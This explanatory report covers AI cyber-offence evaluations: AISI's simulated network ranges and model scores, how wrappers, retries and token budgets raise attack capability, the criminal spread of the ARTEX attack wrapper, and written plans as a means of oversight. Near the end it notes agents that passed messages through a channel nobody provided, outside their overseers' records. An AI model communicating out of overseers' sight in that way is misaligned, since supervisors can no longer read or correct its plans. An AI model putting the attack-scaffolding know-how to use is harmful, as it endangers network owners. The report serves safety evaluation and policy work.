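Anthropic's report includes no victims' names, log extracts or indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as network addresses) that help other defenders look for the same attackers. Security researchers criticised these gaps when the report came out. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others compared the campaign to the automated hacking toolkits that attackers have used for decades.

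The 80% to 90% figure deserves the most doubt. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured tactical work, and it could see only what happened on its own service. Any planning the operators did in meetings or with other software wouldn't appear in Claude's records, so the true human share could be considerably higher than the figure implies.

Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence and recommends AI for that purpose in the report, so it has a commercial reason to make the model look powerful. But it also makes an embarrassing admission, that attackers used its product for some time before it stopped them. The basic claim, that a capable group used Claude to automate much of several intrusions, is plausible. Later government tests make it easier to believe that a model can do such work, though they can't confirm what happened in this case.

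### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) gives results for The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

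Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes two later open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | – |
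| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as big as that between 3 and 6 would appear about a quarter of the time. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of an improvement, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

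*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the wrapper as a ReAct-style loop, like the simplest of the GAIA wrappers, that compacts a long history into a summary written by the model. The wrapper tells the model whether it has finished the whole attack, but not whether it is getting closer. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, counting both input and output, so if the loop sends 100,000 tokens of history with every request, the budget runs out after about 1,000 requests.

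This wrapper had no search tree and no separate planner. The model had to decide what to do throughout the attack, helped only by its own summaries and the final signal that it had succeeded. People had built the network to include a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal, so a route was guaranteed to exist, though the model still had to find it.

The range is also easier than a well-defended network because it has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

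### More tokens or more attempts

In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer version and found that it completed most of the steps on average, but its progress had almost levelled off by the end of that budget. Three of the other four models were still improving at the limit. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the oldest and had stalled much earlier.

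Starting a new attempt may still help a model when extending the current one no longer does. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, ten attempts would give a 65% chance. Even about the simplest possible wrapper, one that starts again after a failure, could therefore make an unreliable attacker fairly reliable.

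Retrying is harder on a real network because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the way in, whereas AISI can reset its range. Attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, as GPT-4's repeated Blocksworld plans did, so treating them as independent probably overestimates the chance of success.

### A network with no planted route

By December 2026, AISI had a harder test called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and in which nobody had deliberately left a route to the goal. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

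The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is much stronger evidence of planning than finishing The Last Ones, because the models had no prepared route to follow.

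The test had flaws, however. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they could skip part of the attack. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Every completed run on Zero Energy succeeded, so a better wrapper couldn't raise these two models' scores there, but it could make the attacks cheaper or faster, or help on a harder network.

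### What a stalled attack says about planning

The argument that a model is "safe for now because it cannot plan" assumes that some serious harm requires a long plan. Testers then watch the model fail at long tasks and conclude that it can't cause that harm. That observation no longer holds for GPT-6 Astra, at least for attacks on small simulated networks. With a weaker model, testers may correctly observe that it fails but wrongly attribute the failure to an inability to plan.

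AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the record of a run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep up a long plan. If it lacked only the skill, a specialised tool or a few minutes of human help could get it past that step, and it might then carry on unaided.

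Testers could start some runs just after the step where the model stalled, to find out whether it lacked a skill or had trouble planning. If the model then gets through several more steps, it probably lacked the skill for the step it stalled on. If it soon loses track again, even though it succeeds at each step when given that step separately, it probably has trouble planning. The second result would support the safety argument better, although a wrapper with a better memory might still fix the problem.

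A tight token budget can also make a model look less able than it is. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt too when the limit was removed. AISI says that both the limit and its simple wrapper make its results understate what models can do.

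The effect of a larger token budget depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On two software engineering benchmarks, going beyond the largest budgets in common use added less than 1.5 points. Newer models generally did more with large budgets, especially on hard tasks, so a test that keeps the same small budget for years can increasingly understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets.

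They used a deliberately plain wrapper and regard their scores as a lower bound. To measure what a determined attacker could achieve, testers would have to build the best wrapper they could. Tracking progress works better with a fixed wrapper, so a single test can't serve both purposes well.

### Wrappers in developers' frameworks and the EU code

The large developers have accepted for some time that they need to test models inside wrappers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that use the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) has testers add scaffolding so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model.

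Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since replaced, called for a new full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic counted in months because it had no better way to measure how much these improvements added.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and sets two standards for the wrappers used in tests. Developers should draw out the model's abilities as fully as the relevant attackers could, and they should test the model the way people are expected to use it, including the scaffolding and tools. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing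 and for abilities that improve after the assessment.

These rules are sensible, but they leave the hardest judgement to the developer, because the EU code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. "The best scaffolds available" also means the best on the day of the test, and a model stays in use much longer. A developer could follow the rule carefully and still miss a danger that appears when someone publishes a better wrapper three months later.

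### How large a margin

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of the gains from scaffolding, tools, prompting and other methods that developers apply after a model's main training. For each method, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

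This unit lets developers calculate a margin. Suppose models in today's wrappers become dangerous at 100 units of training computation. If someone later writes a wrapper worth a fivefold increase in training computation, a model trained with 20 units will be just as dangerous. A developer who wants to be ready for that wrapper has to take precautions at 20 units, even though tests with today's wrappers will show nothing alarming at that level.

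If a second improvement is worth a threefold increase and the two combine perfectly, the limit falls to about 7 units. That limit is probably too strict, since improvements often overlap. In the Battleship experiments, for instance, a good model gained almost nothing from a layer that did work the model could already do.

Davidson and colleagues' numbers are out of date, because they studied much weaker models than today's. They also relied on published benchmark results and ran no experiments of their own. Wrappers have added very different amounts on different benchmarks, so a fivefold gain on one task is little help in predicting the gain on another. The study's estimate supports having a margin more than it supports any particular size for it.

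Retesting last year's models in this year's wrappers would give a more useful estimate. If scores on dangerous tasks had hardly moved, a small margin would be enough. Large gains would suggest that developers had been allowing too small a margin. But a very large margin would place heavy restrictions on models that may never become dangerous.

### Wrappers and open weights spread after release

A pseudonymous developer published the wrapper ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for testing network security. It contains no model, so the user connects one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, and sets a target and a goal. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the program splits the goal into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, while the user watches and can step in.

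By August, criminals were using ARTEX in real intrusions, according to an FBI notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In some of these, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The most common models on the attackers' systems that investigators analysed came from DeepSeek's relatively cheap Flash family. The FBI says ARTEX allows small groups to run several campaigns at once and helps people with little expertise.

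The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others had already copied it, and modified versions continue to spread. In November, the security company Check Point Research counted 1,608 ARTEX dashboards that anyone could reach over the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any dashboards hidden on private networks, so it is only a rough guide to criminal use.

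A company that runs its own model can respond to a new wrapper, as Anthropic did when it banned GTG-1002's accounts and improved its detection. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies, watch how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. The developer's safety margin therefore has to cover every wrapper people will write for as long as the model is worth using.

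AISI estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published a joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI had reported the first success by any model only about three months earlier. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights.

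K3 was still well behind the best closed models, averaging 17 steps to their 28.5. In a separate test of 41 tasks, it never produced a working exploit of the most serious kind, while the strongest models did so on about 20. A wrapper that gives K3 better memory or more attempts may not make up for these missing skills.

Price also matters. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro made less progress on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeating runs doesn't help a model that has almost no chance of success.

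### Plans in readable text

Some researchers also argue that wrappers make AI safer. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says he would rather AI systems reach a given level of ability by splitting work into steps that people can understand than through more training of a network that nobody can read. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent that stores its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language is easier to instruct and inspect.

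If a wrapper saves a plan to a file and each later call reads the file for its next step, a supervisor can read the plan before the agent acts and delete a dangerous step. This is much easier than finding a plan in the activity of a neural network. The limits of a single forward pass also help the supervisor. If a model can work out only about seven steps of a simple graph without writing anything down, it will usually have to write out a long plan somewhere.

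GTG-1002's wrapper kept files recording what Claude had found, what it had taken and how far each attack had progressed. The attackers could use these files to resume an attack after a break or hand it to another operator. Anthropic could investigate because the model ran on its service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, only they could have read the files.

Readable plans are therefore more useful against an agent that misbehaves in its owner's system than against an owner who intends harm. Even then, the supervisor needs to see the text that contains the plan. Reasoning models now do much of their planning within a single call, in a chain of thought that outsiders may see only in summary. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in its own shorthand. Agents can also communicate outside the wrapper's records, as they did in the Hugging Face incident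 of July 2026, when they shared messages through a channel nobody had provided for them.

The written plan also has to guide what the agent does. If deleting a step stops the agent from taking it, owners can control the agent by editing the plan. Otherwise, the plan is only a description of the agent's behavior, and it may be wrong. Owners can test this by changing plans and watching what happens, but they have to repeat the test as models change, because a newer model may need the plan less.

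### Harmful goals without a quick check

Many harmful goals are hard to check, which limits what some wrappers can add. Program search needs a fast automatic score, and repeated guessing needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Parts of a network attack can be checked this way, since a system either grants access or refuses it. But nobody can run thousands of trials to see whether a propaganda campaign changes an election or whether a new disease spreads as intended.

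McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on ordinary benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting a model submit more answers raised its success rate by 25 points when the wrapper marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9 points when it didn't. On FrontierMath and a set of command-line tasks, the difference was too small to be statistically clear. A model without a reliable check is therefore at a disadvantage on some tasks, but it may be able to judge its own progress on others.

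On the cyber ranges, the models always learned when they had succeeded, so those results can't show how well they would do without that signal. GTG-1002's attackers had no such signal for the things they cared about most, such as whether stolen documents were valuable, so people had to review the documents. Zero Energy suggests that this may become less of a problem as models improve, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra designed experiments to check their own ideas as they worked.

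Safety testers, too, can't easily measure whether a model can achieve a harmful goal that has no quick check, with or without a wrapper. They can score a network attack because the cyber range records every step. A lack of alarming test results is therefore weaker evidence of safety for goals without a quick check than for goals with one.
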